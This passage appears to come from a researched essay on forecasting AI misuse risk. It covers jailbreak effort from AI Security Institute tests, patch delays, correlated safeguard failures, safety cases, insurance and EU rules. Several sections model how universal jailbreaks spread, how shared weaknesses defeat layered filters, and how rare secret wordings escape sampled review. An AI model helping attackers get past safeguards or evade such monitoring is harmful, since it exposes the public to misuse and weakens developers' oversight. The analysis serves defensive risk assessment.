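The four views differ partly because they assume different speeds of change. A company can use the failure rate per attempt from a safety test to plan for the next three months if people keep attacking its chatbot in the same ways, but a better attack found in the first week would make that rate out of date almost at once. Ordinary requests seem to change slowly, since changes in what users asked caused little of the largest errors in OpenAI's replays, but the evidence on attacks is less reassuring.

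### What a 40-fold rise in effort means

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests in which British government experts posed as attackers and tried to get past AI systems' safeguards. They found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works for many harmful requests, in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

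The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with misusing biology. Getting past the safeguards took an expert 10 minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. The improvement followed more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks and new layers of protection at several companies, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen.

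This comparison involves only two models, and progress elsewhere was uneven. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent models, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The AI Security Institute also cautions that getting a model to answer a harmful request may not indicate the risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

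Seven hours of an expert's time is a cost to the attacker. To turn it into a probability, a forecaster has to know how many people are searching, how long each of them is willing to spend, how skilled they are and whether they share what they find. Suppose a search takes H hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long the attacker has already spent. An attacker who is willing to search for b hours then succeeds with probability

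1 − e^(−b/H).

| Time the attacker will spend | If a search takes 10 minutes on average | If a search takes 7 hours on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% |
| 10 hours | practically 100% | 76% |
| 40 hours | practically 100% | 99.7% |

The stronger safeguard stops most experts who give up after an hour, but almost none who spend a working week trying to get past it. Novices would take longer, so a forecaster needs a separate H for them.

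Sharing changes the result even more. If 100 experts each search for an hour without sharing what they find, about 13 of them will get past the stronger safeguard. If they share, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and then all 100 can use the same attack. If they spread those 100 hours evenly over a month, the first successful attack takes about two days on average for the stronger safeguard and about an hour for the weaker one.

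The Institute's two figures also depend partly on whether an attack has already been shared. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, whereas the seven-hour test required a new jailbreak. If somebody published the new one, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the company blocked it. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so finding new ones could take fewer expert hours even if safeguards stay the same.

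According to the Institute, strong safeguards help by causing a delay. This can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Open models limit that period because anyone can download them and cheaply remove their safeguards. When the Institute published its report, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models.

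### How fast the number of attempts can rise

The number of failures also depends on the number of attempts, and recent cyberattacks show how fast that number can change. Most of them are attacks on ordinary computer networks by people using AI, so they are only indirect evidence about attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. They are more direct evidence about the cybercrime losses that Murray and colleagues tried to forecast.

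In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about AI-driven attacks. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It found no new kinds of weakness. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Cheaper attempts can lead to many more successes, as with the shared tool in an earlier example.

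The size of the British rise is unclear, because Martin gives no count of attacks. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to the end of August 2026, or about five a day, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, and that figure could serve as a baseline for later counts. The number of attackers is harder to determine. The security company Infrawatch has found attack software of this kind on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. But one attacker can run many machines, and some of the machines may belong to legitimate security testers, for whom developers originally wrote the software.

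Japan has published monthly figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* give the commission's preliminary counts of leaks through unauthorized access in 2026. They imply these daily rates:

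| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the rate in spring and five times the rate in September. At the start of October, a forecaster who used the average of the previous 30 days would have predicted about 10 reports a day, a fifth of the actual number. If reports arrived evenly within each month, that average would still have been nearly 40% too low on October 16. A seven-day average would have caught up within a week, but in spring chance alone would typically have moved it by about 16%, compared with 8% for the 30-day average, even if the reports were independent. Online forecasting methods also catch up after a jump like this, but only after making errors.

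These figures count organizations that noticed a leak and reported it. They could rise because people attack more often, more attacks succeed or victims get better at noticing leaks. Some break-ins reported in October may have happened months earlier. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications companies. NDTV Profit's *Millions Of Records, Dozens Of Companies* (2026) cautions that the available reporting doesn't show AI was responsible for every incident.

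A single attack can also produce many reports. In October, an attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier disabled services for 495 clients, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. If every client had reported a leak, that attack would account for about 60% of the commission's October total. ASCII.jp's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) records 85 disclosures by listed Japanese companies and their subsidiaries in the first full week of November, 56 of them from one email service, and 14 disclosures the next week.

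A second count shows a much smaller rise. *Se disparan las filtraciones de datos por ciberataques* (2026) explains that MM Research Institute, a market research firm in Tokyo, counts leaks that organizations or the media have made public and removes duplicates. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that the firm found 454 leaks from January to September and a total of 485 by October 13. The daily rate for those 13 days was 1.4 times the average for the first nine months. In the commission's figures, the October rate was 7.5 times the average for April to September. The institute's figure may be too low because some companies announce a leak long after reporting it, or never announce it. A forecaster cannot get the number of attacks from either count.

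Attackers may also be choosing different targets. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, but AI agents are cheap enough to examine everyone else closely too. MM Research Institute counted 195 leaks at organizations with 300 or fewer employees in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. A small company with weak defences may have had few break-ins because attackers didn't have time for it. Its past rate of break-ins would then be a poor forecast once AI agents saved attackers that time. The same could be true of a little-known chatbot that few people have tried to attack.

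### When developers respond

Defenders also adapt, which can make a risk forecast too high. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) argue that developers respond when they catch an attempt to cause harm, so later attempts are less likely to succeed.

Suppose one wording of an attack works half the time and people would use it 1,000 times if nobody blocked it, causing 500 failures. If the company has a 2% chance of noticing each use and blocks the wording as soon as it notices one, people will use it about 50 times on average and cause about 25 failures. A forecaster who ignored the blocking would predict about 20 times as many failures as would occur on average.

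The size of this effect depends on what the developer does once it detects an attack. It can block the wording, ban the account, strengthen the safeguard or withdraw the model. Some developers also reward people for reporting jailbreaks, so that they hear about each one before it spreads. None of this works well for an open model because, as the AI Security Institute points out, the developer can't patch copies that other people are running.

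A developer may also respond slowly. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut a system down still takes an hour. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that the main obstacle to automating defence is usually organizational politics. Defenders have to show that an automatic action won't harm the business, whereas attackers don't mind if their tools break something. A chatbot company has a similar problem if a hasty block would also stop legitimate users. Chismon therefore expects the threat from AI-assisted attacks to grow and thinks automated defence might struggle to keep up. The NCSC suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first.

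Current attack software is easy to notice because it sends so many requests. The NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. If stealthier software halved the 2% chance of detection in the earlier example, the expected number of failures would double to about 50, even if the company still responded immediately.

### From a discovery to a patch

In the first section's example, a shared wording added about 50 failures a day to the chatbot's usual one. Suppose somebody discovers and posts this wording on day t, and the company blocks it D days later. If the chatbot otherwise has r failures a day, the expected total over the first 90 days is

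90r + 50D,

as long as the company blocks the wording before the 90 days are over. The date of the discovery, t, doesn't affect the total, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict it.

| Delay before the patch | Total failures if r = 1 | Total failures if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 140 | 95 |
| 7 days | 440 | 395 |
| 14 days | 790 | 745 |
| 30 days | 1,590 | 1,545 |

Halving the rate at release prevents 45 failures however long the patch is delayed, while patching after 7 days instead of 14 prevents 350. When r is 1 and the delay is longer than 1.8 days, the shared wording causes more failures than everything else combined.

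The delay matters even more if the wording spreads gradually. Suppose it causes one failure on the first day and the daily number doubles after that. The total after D days is 2^D − 1, which is 7 after three days, 127 after a week and 1,023 after ten days. Each extra day roughly doubles the total until most people who want the wording have it.

So far the example takes the discovery for granted. To allow for the chance of one, suppose attackers spend M hours searching during the 90 days and need H hours on average for each find. If the finds don't overlap, the expected total is

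90r + 50D × M/H.

With r at 1, M at 21 hours, H at 7 hours and D at 7 days, attackers make three finds on average and the total is 1,140. Either doubling H to 14 hours or halving the delay would reduce the total to 615. The forecast can therefore use the Institute's measure of effort, but it also needs M, which the company can only estimate. M may also fall if a better defence deters attackers.

The company can much more easily measure how long it takes to block a new jailbreak. Its testers can start using one without warning the security staff and time the response. Several such drills would show how much harm a typical discovery is likely to do, even if nobody can predict how many discoveries there will be.

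Drills like these are a better guide to jailbreaks that spread than to secret ones. Suppose the company reviews a random 1% of uses and recognizes every failure it sees. It would take about a day to find a wording that people use 100 times a day. But someone who uses a secret wording only once has a 99% chance of escaping review. If that one answer contains everything they need, a later patch won't prevent the harm.

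## Shared causes of failure and the limits of insurance

If a thousand failures all depend on the same wording, one patch can stop them all. For the same reason, a forecaster learns little more from them than from a single failure.

### How much correlated tests are worth

Suppose testers try 100 wordings 100 times each, and 2% of the 10,000 attempts get past the chatbot's safeguard. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. But attempts with the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. The correlation between two such attempts, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. If ρ is 0.5, a wording that has worked once has a 51% chance of working on the next attempt.

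To see the effect on the margin of error, divide n attempts into groups of m with the same wording, and let p be the success rate per attempt. Each attempt adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of successes. Its correlation with the other m − 1 attempts in its group adds another (m − 1)ρ × p(1 − p). The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent attempts, so the test is worth only as much as

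n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. This number is the *effective sample size*. For the 10,000 attempts, it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 198 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 2.7 points |

Real correlations can be high enough to matter. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4 answered one version of a dangerous request 19% of the time. If the other 25 versions had never worked, the correlation ρ would have been about 0.18, and 100 attempts with one wording would have been equivalent to about five independent ones.

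With 100 wordings and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 200, however often each wording is repeated. Testers would do better to try 10,000 different wordings once each, although wordings written by one person or program may also share weaknesses. The formula is also only a rough guide when a test finds no failures, because the chance of that result depends on more than the correlation.

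### Safeguards that fail together

Companies often protect a chatbot with several layers of defense. One filter might check the request, the model might refuse, and another filter might check the answer. If each layer misses 1% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three.

Now suppose the layers have a common weakness, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same data, and a share γ of attacks hits it. For the other attacks, the layers still miss 1% each, independently. Then

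P(all miss) = γ × P(all miss | common weakness) + (1 − γ) × 0.01³

≤ γ + (1 − γ) × 0.01³.

If γ is 0.1% and the common weakness defeats every layer, about one attack in a thousand gets through, a thousand times as many as if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference to that number, while halving γ would nearly halve it. Eslamimehr (2026) proves the general version of this bound in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards. These assumptions therefore cannot guarantee a joint failure rate per attack below γ, however good the individual layers are.

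The common weakness may not defeat every layer, though. If it only raises each layer's miss rate to 50%, all three layers miss an eighth of the attacks that exploit the weakness, and about one in 8,000 of all attacks gets through. That is still over 100 times the rate if the layers failed independently.

A company can't detect a shared weakness by testing each layer separately, because each layer misses about 1% of attacks whether or not the weakness exists. It has to send the same attacks through all the layers. With 10,000 test attacks, it would expect about ten to get through if γ is 0.1% and the weakness defeats every layer, but almost certainly none if the layers are independent. Eslamimehr recommends measuring γ in adversarial tests and using layers with different suppliers and training data. Different models can still fail on the same inputs, as in the medical study where all 34 models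 got the worst question wrong.

Adaptive users also make γ unstable, because someone who finds the common weakness can use it in every attack. In that person's attacks, γ is close to 100%, whatever value the company measured in its tests.

### Multiplying confidence in a safety argument

Before releasing a system, a developer may write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of one. In that part, the argument is that if somebody used AI for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would notice and take its system offline within seven days. Monitoring would have to detect the attack within one day, staff would have to revise the safety case within the next five, and the company would have to switch the system off within one more. These three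 claims, and the assumptions that connect them to the evidence and the conclusion, make up the argument's seven parts.

If all seven parts have to hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needs a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 90% each, confidence in the conclusion is 48%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for claims like these, and the complete safety case contains many more such claims.

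The claims are probably not independent, because the same staff, budget and research may support all three. Overlapping failures are dangerous in layered safeguards, where an attacker has to defeat every layer, but they make an argument of this kind more likely to hold, because it fails if any one part fails. With seven parts at 90% each, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 90%, if they would only ever fail together. It can't be below 30%, because the chance that at least one part fails is at most seven times 10%, or 70%. This lower bound holds however the parts are related, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes independence.

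The greater danger is that one team overestimates all seven probabilities for the same reason. If it believes each is 99.3% when independent claims of this kind hold 97% of the time, the whole argument has an 81% chance of holding instead of 95%. Backup arguments can also mislead a developer. Two independent arguments that are each 90% likely to be sound give 99% confidence if either would be enough, but if both depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second may add nothing.

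Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a safety case gives longer cases lower scores, even when the extra steps make them more careful. Barrett and colleagues used a method from Bloomfield and Rushby, who advise caution with the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for less critical systems.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance is a practical test of whether people can calculate these risks, because an insurer can lose money by misjudging either the average loss or how likely losses are to happen together. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 10,000 companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a €1 million claim this year. The insurer expects 100 claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about ten, so more than 130 claims would be very unusual.

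With a correlation of 0.01 between any two companies, the standard deviation rises to 100. The 10,000 policies spread the risk only about as well as 99 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size. If all the companies fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €10 billion in the other. The expected loss is €100 million a year in all three cases, but the insurer needs much larger reserves in the last one.

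In a 1982 book, Berliner set out eight criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, combine them into six and apply them to AI. Three of their examples are made-up answers from an AI system, employees who use AI tools without permission, and a failure in a model on which many companies depend:

| Criterion | Made-up answers | Unauthorized use | Failure of a shared model |
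|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate their probability and size | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Yes | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss is limited | Yes | Partly | No |
| Insurer and customer can agree on a price | Yes | Partly | No |
| The customer's side doesn't cause the loss on purpose | Yes | No | Yes |

The "yes" for whether made-up answers are independent is generous. A wrong answer may affect only one customer, but many companies use the same few models, and an update to one model could make it less reliable for all of its users on the same day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers supply the models for over 80% of business use. Common causes can also be legal. A court ruling that makes companies liable for their chatbots' advice could increase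 the expected claims of every insured company at once.

Attacks by outsiders meet the last criterion, which concerns the insured company's own intentions. Insurers have long covered other crimes by outsiders, such as burglary. But Trout and colleagues expect criminal misuse to remain hard to price, partly because insurance can encourage crime. For example, a ransomware gang may prefer victims whose insurers will pay. If more companies then bought cover, an insurer relying on past claims would underestimate future ones.

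### AI losses that insurers cover or exclude

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public information up to May 2026. They could identify a position on coverage in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, about 53% were explicitly covered, 20% were excluded, and 27% were *silent*, meaning the policy neither clearly covers nor excludes the loss. These figures describe what insurers advertise, not what they would pay, and each combination counts once regardless of how many customers have that kind of policy.

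Insurers advertise cover for risks including made-up answers, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information and declining accuracy. Several also cover attacks that cause an AI system to misclassify something, so an adaptive attacker doesn't automatically make a risk uninsurable. However, Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses of many customers when a shared model fails. They also found no explicit cover for a company that lies about what its AI can do, which is consistent with the usual exclusion for intentional acts.

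Many other losses may still fall under older policies. A self-driving car accident could come under general liability insurance, and discrimination by an AI hiring tool under employment insurance, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Insurers often price these policies without considering AI. That can be expensive because, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out, a chatbot may give thousands of customers the same bad answer, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one.

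American insurers have therefore prepared to exclude these losses. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. The marketplace counted by state, so one insurer's exclusion can appear many times.

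An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer says that nobody may know how widely insurers apply AI exclusions until customers renew their policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a filing in which the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. Another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

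Insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). This is compatible with the 53% figure because most companies have not bought the new AI policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other policies, including those that protect company directors.

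Correlated losses are one of the main reasons insurers are cautious. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't price the risk that a fault in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once. Some insurers will cover a company's AI losses up to $50 million but exclude failures of the underlying model. To apply such an exclusion, they would need detailed logs showing whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

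A shortage of data is another reason. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the new policies, and two of the main specialist firms had been selling them for less than two years. In a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents, they found none caused by declining accuracy, which seven products cover. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The comparison is rough because declining accuracy rarely makes the news, but it suggests insurers don't just cover whatever they have seen most often.

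Trout and colleagues argue that waiting for claims data won't help much, because AI systems change too fast for old losses to predict new ones. They propose testing each customer's system under normal conditions to estimate how often it fails, and attacking it to estimate how bad a failure could be. The insurer would multiply these estimates by the amount of use and add a charge for correlated losses, which they consider the most uncertain part of the price. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance and therefore has an interest in the answer.

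### Insuring without a precise probability

Insurers can sometimes manage with less information than these objections suggest. *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, which Woo wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, argues that assessing a risk is different from predicting the next event. No seismologist can say when the next big Californian earthquake will come, but an insurer only needs to know how likely losses of various sizes are over the coming months. Woo, who worked for a company that models catastrophes, thinks insurers can estimate losses from terrorism in the same way.

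Woo's model allows for some adaptation. After a major attack, governments tighten security and terrorists wait until it relaxes. If successful attacks occur at a rate of U per year while security is relaxed, and tight security relaxes at a rate of V per year, the long-run number of attacks per year is

UV/(U + V).

Suppose U is 0.5 and V is 0.25. On average, a successful attack then comes two years after security is relaxed, and security stays tight for four years after the attack. That makes one attack every six years. If security stayed tight for ten years instead, there would be one every 12 years. An insurer could use such a rate without knowing the next target, but would still need U and V. Woo admits that the calculation depends on experts' subjective probabilities and that disagreements among the experts add to the uncertainty.

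Brown and Cox's two-target example supports part of this argument. The chance that the attacker strikes A ranges from 0% to 40%, depending on what the attacker can find out. But without any defences, the expected number of deaths at A and B together ranges only from 600,000 to 720,000. An insurer that covered both targets would therefore care much less about the attacker's knowledge than a defender who has to choose which one to protect. The insurer would still have to know how often attacks happen.

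Caps on payments further reduce the need for an exact probability. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with an annual limit of €10 million, to companies that use the same model. It can't lose more than €1 billion in a year. If the annual chance of a failure that triggers all 100 policies is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss is between €1 million and €50 million. But the insurer also has to keep €1 billion available, which costs €100 million a year if its investors want an extra 10% for this.

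The insurer then has to charge between €101 million and €150 million in total. A fiftyfold range in the probability changes the price by only about half, because most of the price pays for the reserve. The cover is still expensive, at €1 million to €1.5 million a year for each company. An insurer that could use the same reserve for unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, could charge less. Woo mentions a similar price for terrorism risk. One estimate was that investors would want 12% to 20% a year to take it on through bonds, though Woo notes that this range did not come from any quantitative analysis.

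Whether insurers cover a risk is an imperfect test of whether it can be calculated. An insurer may sell cover without a good estimate of the probability of a loss if the cap on payouts is low enough and the price high enough. It may also exclude a risk that it could calculate. Leung and colleagues point out that some insurers exclude losses that others cover, which suggests that these exclusions reflect business decisions more than an inability to calculate the risk.

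A cap can also leave the insurer exposed if the contract doesn't define which losses count as one event. According to Trout and colleagues, billions of dollars depended on whether the September 11 attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose 1,000 people use the same wording against a chatbot, each causing €10,000 of damage, and the policy pays up to €1 million per event. The insurer owes €1 million if this counts as one event and €10 million if it counts as a thousand. The contract therefore has to address the shared cause that also complicates the forecast. Scenarios like those that Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to assess could help insurers find such ambiguities before a loss.

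Even capped private insurance against the largest losses may disappear when people need it most. After September 11, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Lenders required cover that borrowers could no longer buy, which halted construction projects, and airlines stopped flying until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that something similar could follow a major AI disaster. They think private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more.

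Leung and colleagues suggest arranging further cover in advance, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents. Private insurers there pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. AI developers could similarly pool their largest risks, with the government covering losses beyond the pool. Leung and colleagues expect this government backstop to appear last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

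The parties can agree on who pays for each layer without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. But they need some idea of that probability to decide what the government should charge for its guarantee. If the charge is too low, taxpayers subsidize the risk, and developers have less reason to reduce it.

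## Whether a decision needs a single number

Unlike a government setting the charge for its guarantee, a company deciding whether to buy a safeguard may only need to know whether the probability of a loss is above a certain level. Suppose the safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, the safeguard saves p × L on average, so it is worth buying when p is above

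C/L.

This is the *break-even probability*. For a safeguard that costs $2 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion, it is 0.2%.

Suppose the company's evidence rules out any probability below 0.5% or above 5%. Every value in this uncertainty set is above 0.2%, so the company should buy the safeguard. Forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can agree on this, and a better estimate would not change the decision. If the set runs from 0.05% to 5%, however, the safeguard is worth less than its price at the low end and much more than its price at the high end.

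The company can still compare the two mistakes it might make. If it buys the safeguard and p is 0.05%, it has spent $2 million to save $0.5 million on average, so it is $1.5 million worse off. If it doesn't buy the safeguard and p is 5%, it is $48 million worse off on average. A company that wants to minimize its largest possible mistake will buy the safeguard. It also shouldn't pay more than $1.5 million for research to narrow the range, because learning that it doesn't need the safeguard would save it at most that much.

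Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies do. The break-even calculation should therefore use the difference a safeguard makes. If it lowers the probability of the loss from p₀ to p₁, it is worth buying when

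p₀ − p₁ > C/L.

If the $2 million safeguard halves the probability, it is worth buying only if p₀ is above 0.4%. If it also deters attackers, so that the probability falls to a sixth as in the earlier example, p₀ only has to be above 0.24%. A company that ignored deterrence would wrongly reject the safeguard if p₀ was 0.3%.

The cost matters just as much. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which would be $20 million on $100 million of computing. The break-even probability for preventing a $1 billion loss would be 2%. Because 2% falls within a range of 0.5% to 5%, that range would no longer be enough to decide whether to use the monitoring.

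A range may also be too wide when a company has to choose between safeguards. Suppose two safeguards cost $2 million each. One would save between $5 million and $50 million on average, and the other between $8 million and $20 million. Both are worth buying, but a company that can afford only one needs to know more about the probabilities.

### What European rules require

The AI Act's definition of risk, as published by the European Commission, combines probability and severity but doesn't specify how precise the probability has to be. In *AI-Related Risk*, the philosophers of science Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that the definition is "not enough" for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. They would add three components from research on natural disasters: the *hazard*, which is the source of harm, the *exposure* of people and property to it, and their *vulnerability*.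 For a volcano, these are the eruption, the people and buildings in its path, and how badly prepared they are.

Each component suggests a different kind of response. Governments can ban asbestos to remove a hazard or close a damaged bridge to reduce exposure, and computer users can install spam filters to reduce their vulnerability. Reducing vulnerability is especially useful against users who adapt, because it can help however they get past a safeguard. If better security at hospitals would halve the damage from any cyberattack, it would halve the expected loss whether the annual probability of an attack was 0.05% or 5%. But if an attack would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage, the expected saving is $250,000 a year at the lower probability and $25 million a year at the higher one. The three components therefore help more with finding measures than with deciding how much to spend on them.

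The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign as a way to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The chapter's examples are a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high" impact, and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

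Even the most numerical of these examples uses ranges, so a developer can comply without giving a single probability. But numerical ranges are more useful for decisions than words like "unlikely". A range of 0.5% to 5% is entirely above a break-even probability of 0.2%, whereas "unlikely" could mean a probability above or below it.

A signatory must also decide whether each risk is acceptable before it releases a model. To do this, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The signatory must leave a safety margin for several kinds of error, including the past inaccuracy of similar assessments and the chance that people will get around the safeguards.

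The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but leaves its size to the developer, and that choice can matter more than the estimate. Suppose a developer will accept a probability of at most 0.2%. If its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, like OpenAI's replay forecasts, it might require an estimate below 0.13%. To allow for an error as large as the worst in those forecasts, a factor of 21, it would need an estimate below 0.01%.

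The code partly allows for adaptation by requiring signatories to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that safeguards have become much less effective. Attacks can multiply within a month, so the protection depends mostly on whether developers notice that their safeguards have weakened.

Signatories recognize the importance of the *precautionary principle* where the scientific evidence is too poor for a complete assessment. Under this principle, uncertainty does not justify failing to guard against serious harm. Signatories also accept that their measures should be proportionate to the risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching the Act's requirements to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity. A developer with poor evidence could then face stricter requirements than one with the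 same average estimate but better evidence, which would give the first developer a reason to test more.

### What triggers safeguards at AI companies

AI companies' policies mostly depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Its staff consider how likely severe harm is, but the model's capability triggers the process.

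On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. By September 1, it had more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

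A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a capability is planning for the worst case in its uncertainty set, so it doesn't have to decide how probable the capability is. This rule also encourages testing, because a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards has to show that it doesn't need them.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. OpenAI has begun rewriting its safety framework, which mostly dates from 2023, because its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

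Capability triggers have a practical advantage when users adapt, because a developer can test what a model can do before release without knowing how many people will attack it. But capability is only part of the risk, since a very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify.

Anthropic's policy used to link each capability level directly to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because the total risk also depends on other developers. If half the people who fail to get past one company's safeguard succeed with a competitor's model, the safeguard does the public half as much good, and its break-even probability doubles.

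The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe when it reaches a threshold. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it cannot make guarantees when attackers continually adapt.

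The rewritten policy also introduced regular reports that, according to Anthropic, "quantify risk". But the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) in words rather than numbers. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". Sherman Kent found that people can read very different probabilities into the same phrase, so these words are only useful for a break-even calculation if the company attaches a numerical range to them.

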